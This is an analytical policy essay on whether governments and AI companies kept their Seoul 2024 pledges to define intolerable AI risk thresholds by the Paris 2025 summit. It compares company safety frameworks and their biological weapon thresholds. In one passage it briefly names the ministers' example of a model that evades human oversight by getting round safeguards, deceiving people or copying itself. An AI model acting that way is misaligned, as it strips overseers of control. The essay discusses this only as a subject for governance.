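# The Seoul promise to define intolerable AI risks by the Paris summit, and what came of it

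## What companies and ministers promised in Seoul in May 2024

Critics often accuse the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025, of breaking a promise. They say governments and AI companies had agreed in Seoul nine months earlier that the Paris summit would settle how much risk from advanced AI is too much, and that it did not. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the typical complaint that Seoul "secured commitments to develop concrete risk thresholds" and Paris "ignored them entirely".

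The Paris statement left thresholds out. Whether anyone broke a promise depends on who had promised what, because the Seoul summit produced two pledges about thresholds. Sixteen companies made the first on 21 May 2024. Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union made the second a day later, in much weaker language.

### The summits and the idea of a threshold

The series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the UK gathered governments, companies and researchers to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration there, and the participants decided to meet again roughly every six months. South Korea and the UK hosted the next meeting, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the hosts had added "innovation"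 and "inclusivity" to an agenda that had been about safety. French officials had also told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the following summit, in Paris. That summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a marked turn there from safety towards the adoption of AI.

A risk threshold is a limit, fixed in advance, on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An engineer can estimate that probability for a design and check whether it exceeds the limit.

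Nobody can yet estimate with anything like that precision the chance that an AI model will help someone build a biological weapon, so AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead. These require stronger safeguards once a model can do a specified thing, such as give real help with making a pathogen. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but capability thresholds easier to check, and they advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. When they wrote, in June 2024, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has noted that these terms have no universally accepted definition, so two parties can both promise "thresholds" and mean different things.

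### The companies' pledge

The first sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. The UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that new names were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

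AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, has an opening passage, eight numbered paragraphs and some definitions. The commitments cover only "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed "the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Koessler and colleagues point out that an earlier definition said "today's most advanced models". Removing "today's" means that the frontier moves as models improve.

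The only deadline is in the opening passage, where each company undertakes to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit, showing how it has met the commitments. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Several companies had already begun to publish such frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

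Paragraph I requires companies to assess risks across a model's life, including before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Paragraph II contains the promise people usually have in mind, that companies will set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and will check whether a model has breached them and how close it is to doing so. The rest of the paragraph uses "should" instead of "will". Companies should define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and align them with relevant international agreements that those governments have joined. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

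The commitments did not require companies to choose the same threshold. In *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (23 May 2024), the law firm Freshfields wrote that each company would publish the thresholds at which risks would be "deemed by it" to be intolerable. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition.

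The definitions at the end let companies define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, "and/or other relevant risk factors". No company had to name a probability or a number of deaths. The one general test is that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This still constrains companies, because outsiders cannot check a bare promise to avoid "unacceptable harm". More than two years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that threshold definitions were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities, which the Seoul wording allows.

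Under paragraphs III and IV, companies must describe the mitigations (measures that lower a risk, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing it against theft) that will keep risks within the thresholds. They must also set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest sentence in either Seoul text, but its force depends on the thresholds each company writes for itself, because a company with a very high threshold would hardly ever have to stop.

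The remaining paragraphs cover investment, internal accountability and openness. Companies may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more with trusted actors such as their home governments. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the framework.

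The opening passage allows the signatories' approaches to meeting the commitments, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to "evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. The companies promised to be transparent about any changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". A company therefore keeps to the text if it rewrites a threshold and publishes its reasons, but not if it quietly drops one. It is less clear whether a company could abandon thresholds altogether. Thresholds belong to paragraph II, so a literal reading would allow this if the company explained itself. A stricter reading would not, since an approach can hardly "evolve" into its own absence. On either reading, the clause does not cover the deadline, which is set outside the eight paragraphs.

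The pledge was voluntary and named no penalty. Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, called it "problematic" that companies decide what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it (Jackson, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit*). She wanted regulation, and institutions able to set limits on behalf of the people affected. In a statement for the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

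### The ministers' text

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the several documents that governments signed in Seoul. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders of ten countries and the EU only "note" the companies' commitments and set no thresholds of their own. Critics rely on passages from the ministers' document of the following day, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

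In paragraph 1.2 the ministers recognise their role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI "in our respective jurisdictions". They also acknowledge a role in identifying thresholds at which the risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations", in partnership with companies, civil society, academics and the international community. Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 give two examples of what could pose such a risk. A model might "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. The examples identify subjects for thresholds but do not set them, because the ministers did not say how much assistance counts as meaningful. On the second danger, they noted that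 they needed more evidence about highly autonomous systems.

In paragraph W3, the ministers "plan to collaborate" with the private sector, civil society and academia to identify thresholds for severe risk and define the capabilities that could pose it, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. This is only a plan to work with others in the hope of producing proposals, and the text does not identify who would consider them. The ministers never promise that the Paris summit will adopt a threshold, or even vote on one.

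The ministers used "plan" for thresholds but firmer verbs elsewhere in the statement, which suggests that "plan" did not simply mean "promise", even though diplomatic prose is often soft. They write "we are committed" four times, always under the headings of innovation and inclusivity, for instance to easier access to AI resources for small firms and to AI education. On future scientific reports about AI risk, they "resolve to work together".

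The ministers also wrote of "severe" risks, where the companies used "intolerable". "Severe" describes how bad a risk would be without safeguards, whereas "intolerable" means that nobody should run it. A model could cross the ministers' threshold and still go on sale with good safeguards, and the ministers attached no consequence to crossing it. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, distinguished the two ideas in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government press release that closed the summit. She described the companies' thresholds as those "beyond which they won't release their models" and said countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

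| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who promised | 16 companies, later 20 | Ministers of 27 countries, and the EU |
| What | A published safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and no development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep risks below them | Joint work to identify thresholds for severe risk, leading to proposals |
| By when | The summit in France | Before the summit in France |
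| How firmly | Voluntary, but worded as an undertaking | Non-binding, worded as a plan and an ambition |
| Common thresholds? | No, each company sets its own | Joint work on them, but no promise to adopt any |

### How the wording grew

The stronger version of the ministers' promise came from the UK government, one of the hosts, which said in the same press release that countries were agreeing for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI. The ministers' sentence about thresholds does not include the word "shared". That can reasonably be inferred from a plan to work on them together, but "agreeing to develop" thresholds goes well beyond an ambition to develop proposals. The release also said countries had "committed to working with companies" on safeguards, where the ministers had acknowledged a need. One paragraph further down, it used the more modest wording, saying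 that countries "set the ambition of developing proposals" for discussion ahead of the French summit.

Trade journalists described the promises in stronger terms. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* was headlined "27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk", and its summary replaced the ministers' "severe" with "unacceptable", which is close to the companies' "intolerable". The article also quoted Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, on the need for international agreement on red lines where AI development would become unacceptably dangerous. Her original remark, in the UK government release of 21 May, welcomed the companies' pledge and ended with "without adequate mitigation", a phrase Computer Weekly left out. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* put the subheading "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France" over its account of the companies' pledge and referred to "agreed-upon thresholds",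 although a few lines later it said the companies would define them ahead of the French summit.

Sloan (2024) went further still in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, writing in Fortune that participants said they would formally define, by the French summit, the risk benchmarks "that would require regulatory action". Neither pledge contains such a duty to regulate. His article came out on 21 May, before the ministers' session, so he was relying on participants' stated plans rather than the statement they signed. He was more careful about the companies' agreement, noting that it had no legal weight and defined no specific thresholds.

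The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) did not inflate the text, reporting only that countries had agreed to work together against severe risks. But even careful researchers merged the companies' and ministers' promises. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, first quotes the companies' promise on intolerable risk and then says governments announced "their intent to define these thresholds" before the French summit. The word "these" implies that the ministers' promise was also about intolerable risk, and the description omits that they promised proposals for consideration.

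The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that wanted international thresholds and so had reason to hold governments to any promise of them, read the statement more narrowly. *AI risk thresholds*, its recommendations for the Paris summit, quoted the ministers as recognising a role in identifying thresholds. It then asked the countries to take "first steps" in Paris, the first of which was to agree that the world needed international thresholds.

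## What governments did before Paris and what the summit agreed

After the Seoul summit, ministers had just under nine months to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk. No joint proposal from them can be found. Other organisations worked on the question in the meantime, so governments could have started from some of that work in Paris.

### Work on thresholds before the summit

The OECD made the broadest attempt. It opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024, as Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds* records, and later extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. In the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, its secretariat asked whether the computing power used to train a model is a sound basis for a threshold, how governments or companies could set specific thresholds, and what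 should follow when a system exceeds one. One reason the secretariat gave for its interest was that "27 countries and 16 AI companies committed to setting risk thresholds" in Seoul, which overstates what the ministers had pledged.

An expert survey ran alongside the consultation. Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts, most from the OECD's own network, and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The experts rated their agreement with 98 statements. They generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose any breach publicly. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold, how many there should be, or what a company should do after a breach besides reporting it. Some doubted that thresholds suit AI at all. The survey did not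 ask this directly, and Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures discussed the preliminary results on 14 November 2024, three months before the Paris summit. According to the OECD (2025) summary of the meeting, some experts wanted to separate the question of how much risk to tolerate, which is a value judgement, from the question of how much risk a system poses, which evidence can help to answer. Others compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense if danger rises steeply above a certain point. The group also heard a proposal for a 2025 project to identify red lines that would be technically achievable and politically feasible.

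The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) agreed that the world needed international thresholds, and wanted countries to adopt interim ones in Paris rather than wait for better evidence, then revise them over time. It suggested basing them on a model's ability to help with biological synthesis, replicate itself, and alter and improve its own code, together with an upper limit on training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). It argued that radiology and food safety already work in a similar way, with experts agreeing on interim limits when experimental data are scarce. It also asked for common definitions of terms such as "frontier AI", and for each country to commit to having a national AI regulator by the end of 2025.

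Raman and colleagues at Berkeley also preferred imperfect thresholds to none. They consulted people from companies, universities, civil society and government in November and December 2024 and published their paper in February 2025. They count a risk as intolerable if it could do grave damage to people's safety, rights or livelihoods, deepen inequality, or bring about "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The cause could be deliberate misuse, a system failure or a chain of unintended events. This definition is much wider than the ministers' examples of weapons and loss of human oversight, and includes discrimination and misinformation. It may describe the dangers of AI more fully, but governments would probably have found it harder to agree on.

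Raman and colleagues aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, which err on the side of safety when information is limited. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they recommend placing the threshold where a model becomes "substantially more useful" to someone with malicious aims than baseline sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. Expert ratings or a statistical test could show whether a model has reached that point. This is more specific than the ministers' "meaningfully assist" because it names a baseline and a way to compare the model with it, though it does not specify how large a difference counts as substantial. Raman and colleagues say that, ideally, an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood would accompany their thresholds.

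On 5 February 2025, five days before the summit opened, Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025) submitted *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the UK government's AI Safety Institute, soon to become the AI Security Institute. They summarised what companies, governments and researchers thought about how to write an effective safety framework, including risk assessment, mitigation and governance. They offered the paper as an overview and "a starting point for further discussion". It was guidance for companies on their own frameworks, so it was no substitute for a proposal from ministers.

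The institute and the OECD also brought experts together at the Paris summit to discuss thresholds. People from the nuclear and aviation industries met representatives of Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and several other organisations. According to the OECD's account of the session, some participants pointed out that frontier AI is new, changes constantly and has many uses, and that there are few past incidents from which to estimate its risks. Others objected that the nuclear industry had also been new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The organisers wrote afterwards that the discussions in Paris "started this urgent process", although the ministers had hoped to have proposals ready before the summit.

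The ministers never promised to publish anything, so officials may have exchanged drafts privately. If they did, there is little public evidence of it. In a survey published in August 2025, Schuett and colleagues cited the Seoul statement as a sign of growing interest in thresholds, but wrote that it was still "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

The UK had not published a threshold of its own either. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability that would trigger government action. The minister Kanishka Narayan named none. He replied that the technology department does not set thresholds in areas that belong to other departments, such as chemical and biological weapons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those departments may have thresholds that they do not publish.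 But the technology secretary had said in Seoul that countries would set thresholds together.

### What the Paris statement contains

The summit's main text, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of signatories, is short and mostly about subjects other than intolerable AI risks. Its priorities include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, helping workers and making AI sustainable. Its concrete measures include a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

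The statement covers safety in one brief paragraph. The signatories write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to international cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and working on transparency. The statement doesn't use the word "risks" anywhere else, and it never uses "threshold", "severe" or "frontier".

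The Paris signatories only "noted" the voluntary commitments, but leaders at the Seoul summit had also only "noted" the companies' commitments, so the verb was no retreat. A commentary published by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, argued that in diplomatic language, noting something falls just short of ignoring it and is far from endorsing it, which is a fair account of the word. Leaving out the governments' own plan was a bigger change. "Voluntary commitments" most naturally refers to the companies' pledge, and the statement does not mention the proposals that ministers had hoped to develop.

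The signatories of the Paris statement named the risk to information integrity and said they would keep working on it. They also raised market concentration and the effects of AI on work. Some news coverage nonetheless reported that the statement mentioned no significant AI risks and no attempts to mitigate them. This is literally wrong, but it is accurate if "significant" means the severe risks that ministers had discussed in Seoul, because nothing in the Paris text concerns weapons or models that evade human control.

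### Who signed and who refused

The Canadian list has 60 signatories: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 21 signed in Paris, as did the EU. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US did not. China, which had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, signed in Paris. South Korea, France, Germany, Japan and Canada also signed. They had declared the ambition to develop proposals, but the Paris text did not mention it.

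When the UK refused to sign the summit declaration, it gave a reason that it has since repeated almost word for word. The minister Twycross (2025) wrote in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. She added that the UK had agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Another minister, Feryal Clark, said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the UK had worked hard on the wording but could not reach agreement on all of it.

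None of these explanations mentions thresholds, though they might well belong among the "harder questions around national security". In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet suggested that the UK's refusal could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. This was their interpretation, and the UK never said that it had refused because the summit set no thresholds.

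The US had different objections, reportedly disliking the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, cites a report in The Times that the US had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. If so, it got only part of what it wanted, because the statement omits existential risk but mentions the UN and the environment.

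The US position had also changed since Seoul. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. That order had required developers of some high-risk systems to share safety test results with the government. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", as Computer Weekly reported. His administration seems unlikely to have agreed to common thresholds, whatever France had put on the agenda.

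### The critics' claims against the texts

Under the Seoul texts, companies were to publish their own thresholds by the Paris summit, and ministers hoped to have proposals before it. Neither text contains an agreement between governments and companies to define red lines for AI in Paris, although news coverage during the week of the summit reported one. "Red line" is also a doubtful term for the two Seoul pledges, because both dealt with risks in the absence of adequate mitigation. Schuett and colleagues use the term for a capability that is unacceptable regardless of mitigations, though they note that this definition is not universal.

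However, the misreading had an official source. On 23 May 2024 the UK technology minister Saqib Bhatti told the House of Commons that countries at Seoul had "agreed to set thresholds" for severe risks, then added that they would develop proposals for discussion ahead of the Paris summit. Answering questions afterwards, he said the companies' thresholds "will be divined [presumably 'defined'] at the AI action summit in France", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit Debate* (2024). Anyone who relied on the British government's account could reasonably have expected thresholds from Paris, though the other 26 countries had signed the ministers' statement and not Bhatti's summary of it.

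Transformer's complaint that Paris entirely ignored the Seoul commitments is true of the ministers' own plan, which the statement left out. It is otherwise overstated, because the signatories at least noted the companies' pledge, and the UK institute and the OECD organised a session on thresholds. Transformer had better reason to expect Paris to build on Seoul, since both pledges used the French summit as their deadline.

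Transformer also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the draft statement's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Russell co-chaired the OECD expert group behind the consultation, so he knew what work was available to governments. His criticism did not depend on any earlier promise.

In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI analyst and forecaster Peter Wildeford (2025) made the broader criticism that the summit "didn't do the one thing it was supposed to do". He meant that governments should use such meetings to reach a shared view of where AI is heading and to press companies for better commitments, including clear thresholds. He thought Paris had not taken "a single step in this direction". That seems right about the official outcome, but it overlooks the expert session. He gave companies credit for continuing to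 work on their commitments, and he was glad that the US and UK had not signed.

Critics have often quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the summit a "missed opportunity". In its statement, Anthropic asked for more attention to keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its effects on the economy. It also asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities. It did not mention the ministers' thresholds or accuse anyone of breaking a promise. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, was harsher and felt that the summit had almost tried to undo Bletchley. CSIS reported that his institute had urged countries not to sign the summit's statement because it found the text vague and unambitious.

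In one of the two RUSI commentaries, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that participating organisations had hastily arranged for company safety frameworks to be presented "offsite", in hotels around Paris. In the other, Campos and Touzet criticised the official programme for leaving out any follow-up from the companies that made commitments in Seoul. CSIS also found that none of these companies presented its framework at the event, and that they used the stage to promote new products instead.

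Three accounts agree, so this evidence is good, but it does not show a breach of either pledge. The companies had promised to publish frameworks by the summit, not to present them there, and France had not promised them a platform. Still, a public session would have let governments question companies about their thresholds and made it obvious which companies had none.

### France's reasons and the summit's defenders

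France openly wanted a wider agenda. According to CSIS, President Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and to include countries that had played little part in earlier meetings. The UK had limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people from 30 countries, whereas France invited more than 1,000 from over 100, which made consensus harder to reach. Of the 58 states that signed in Paris, 37 had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, so they had no stake in its plan for thresholds. They often had more pressing concerns, such as access to the technology. France also had a commercial interest in changing the agenda, and announced more than €109 billion of investment in AI.

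Some observers thought the new subject was better. The commentary from eTrade for all praised the summit for moving from "speculative long-term risks" to jobs, innovation and the public good. It quoted Vance's suspicion that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competition. Wildeford answered that big technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, a Tech Policy Press article by a supporter of the summit, praised the conference for largely ignoring "far-fetched risks".

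In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats but still called the summit a missed opportunity for global governance.

The defenders reasonably argue that earlier summits gave too little attention to harms already under way, but this argument is less convincing as a reason to drop the work on thresholds. One of the ministers' two examples was a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, a risk that does not depend on any theory about machines escaping human control. The summit covered jobs, energy and culture, and could also have included a progress report.

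### Whether governments broke a promise

Governments did not break the Seoul promise as it was worded. They had stated only an ambition to develop proposals for thresholds, so adopting no thresholds at the Paris summit did not breach it. The lack of proposals did fall short of that ambition, but this is a lesser failure than breaking a commitment. Some of the planned collaboration took place, mainly through the UK's institute and the OECD.

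Critics can reply that this is too lenient on governments. The ministers chose the subject and the date themselves. When the date came, most of their countries signed a statement that left the plan out, and no public explanation for dropping it can be found. Governments could have named a new date and given the respectable reason that the OECD's experts could not agree on how to set thresholds. Or they could have adopted interim thresholds of the kind that CFG and the Berkeley researchers recommended. The companies had at least promised to give public reasons if they changed their approach, but the ministers had made no such promise.

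That is a strong criticism of how governments treated their own plan, but it is not evidence that they had promised more than the text contains. It also applies to more governments than most critics blame. France decided what to discuss in Paris, but the proposals were due before the summit, and all 27 governments and the EU were responsible for them, including the two governments that later won praise for refusing to sign.

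## What the companies had published by the February 2025 deadline

The companies' pledge is easier to check than the ministers' plan because the companies promised a specific document by a specific date. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve companies with a published safety framework, out of the 20 that signed the pledge. Ten of the twelve were among the 16 original signatories in Seoul, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined in February 2025.

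At most five of the original 16 companies had a framework by the end of 2024: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Naver and G42. Meta and Microsoft each describe their February 2025 document as a first version, Amazon published its framework for the Paris summit, and Cohere's framework and xAI's draft also date from that February. A claim also circulates that 12 of the 16 had published by December 2024, but it is wrong about both the companies and the date. The mistake may come from METR's December 2025 comparison, which counts twelve policies and mentions the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul.

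### Who published what, and when

The last column of the table shows whether METR found capability thresholds in each document. It is based on METR's March 2025 comparison, the edition closest to the deadline. If a document has no publication date of its own, the table shows "by" and the month by which METR had listed or analysed it.

| Signatory | Document | Date | Capability thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
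| **Original 16** | | | |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025, for the summit | Yes |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023; version 2.0 in October 2024 | Yes |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | No |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Yes |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024; version 2.0 on 4 February 2025 | Yes |
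| IBM | Summary of existing AI governance, not a severe-risk framework | By March 2025 | Not assessed |
| Inflection AI | None | – | – |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | None | – | – |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | No |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta) | By August 2024 | Yes |
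| Samsung Electronics | On-device AI safety framework, not counted by METR | By March 2025 | Not assessed |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | – |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | February 2025 | Draft, with figures left open |
| Zhipu.ai | None | – | – |
| **Joined February 2025** | | | |
| 01.AI | None | – | – |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | Yes, described as illustrative |
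| MiniMax | None | – | – |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | No |

Frameworks published before the pledge counted towards it, because the UK government announced in May 2024 that companies would publish them "where they have not done so already". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*, a page on the company's website, dates its first version to four days before the pledge. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all clearly met the deadline.

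The next three frameworks are harder to date exactly. Microsoft's carries only the month. Amazon researchers Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* that the company published its framework "as part of the Paris AI summit". Wildeford welcomed new frameworks from Microsoft, Amazon and xAI in the week of the summit, so any delay can only have been a few days. METR cites a copy of xAI's draft with a file name dated 20 February, nine days after the summit closed. This is presumably a later copy of the draft Wildeford had seen.

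The evidence for Cohere's publication date is a file name that mentions February 2025. METR's link to G42's framework contains what looks like an upload time on 6 February. METR's index gives no date for Naver's framework, but METR had analysed it by March. Nothing suggests that any of these three companies missed the deadline.

xAI's document is the doubtful one of the ten. The pledge asked companies to show how they had met their commitments, whereas xAI outlined thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. It was published roughly on time, but it was a proposal for a framework.

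Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai missed the deadline. METR's index, which it updated after the summit, still listed nothing from them. IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. METR wrote in a March 2025 footnote that both had published "similar documents" in response to the pledge. Its index is stricter, and describes IBM's document as a summary of existing practices and Samsung's as a framework for AI that runs on devices.

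These six companies could argue that the pledge covers only frontier AI and that they had no frontier models. That is a fair reading of the definition, especially for Samsung's on-device models. But the pledge committed every signatory to publishing a framework, and a company that never expected to build a frontier model had little reason to sign. MiniMax and 01.AI have a better excuse because they joined three days before the summit.

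### How a framework works

Most of the frameworks follow a similar sequence, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets out clearly. The company first looks for the main ways a model could cause severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a biological attack. It then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. This minimum is the capability threshold, which Google DeepMind calls a "critical capability level".

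Google DeepMind promises to run "early warning evaluations" regularly, with an alert threshold meant to be triggered if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Testers give the model extra tools and other aids, since the people who later build products on it will do the same. Without these aids, the company could underestimate what the model can do.

After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. Security measures protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who steals them may be able to remove the safeguards. Deployment measures include training the model to behave safely and detecting misuse. Before a general release, an internal governance body must accept a "safety case", an argument that these measures have reduced the risk enough.

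The last element is a condition for halting. If the available safeguards may not suffice, Google DeepMind's response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The wording of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is much closer to the Seoul promise to stop. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can.

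Microsoft also adds a less demanding screening stage. It first tests its most advanced models, including any whose initial training used more than 10^26 calculations, on general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It concedes that computing power is an imperfect guide to ability. Only models that show frontier capabilities go on to specific tests for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, which Microsoft repeats at least every six months.

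Meta (2025) starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. Under this framework, Meta releases a model if the risk is "moderate", withholds it if the risk is "high", and stops development if the risk is "critical" and Meta cannot mitigate it. The risk is critical if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Meta would then pause and investigate whether other obstacles would still prevent the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new threat scenarios to its framework and assess the model again.

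This makes some sense, since a model that removes one obstacle to a biological attack may leave others in place. But it also means that Meta can resume developing a model under a revised framework after the model has crossed the company's highest threshold.

Google DeepMind and Meta added conditions that are not in the Seoul pledge. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopt similar ones, because some safeguards achieve little if competitors don't use them. Meta promised to protect critical models against hacking as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind's reason is serious, but Meta's wording would let the company reject a security measure as too expensive.

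### Five thresholds for biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best basis for comparison because nearly every framework with thresholds has one for them, often within a wider category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table shows the level at which each of five companies requires stronger safeguards or withholds a model from release. The wording for Anthropic and OpenAI comes from METR's March 2025 comparison. Anthropic made minor changes to its policy that month, so its wording at the deadline may have differed slightly.

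| Company and level | Who would receive help | What the help would have to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with a basic science or technical background | Significantly assist them in obtaining, producing or deploying a CBRN weapon | Online resources from 2023 |
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course | Enable them to create a CBRN threat | Not stated in the threshold |
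| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift 1" | Someone with few resources | Substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties | No use of generative AI |
| Microsoft, "High" | Someone of medium skill, for example with a science education | Give meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a known CBRN threat | Tools available now, including open-weights models |
| Meta, "High" | Small groups of low or moderate skill, in one of several scenarios | Give significant uplift towards a threat scenario, such as complex laboratory work | Existing tools and resources |

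OpenAI and Microsoft also place a model at "High" if it helps an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

The companies agree on the main danger, that a model might give people without specialist training the help they need to make a weapon. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the published biological thresholds as typically "slight variations on the same core capability". The companies had moved some way towards a common threshold, although governments had not agreed on one.

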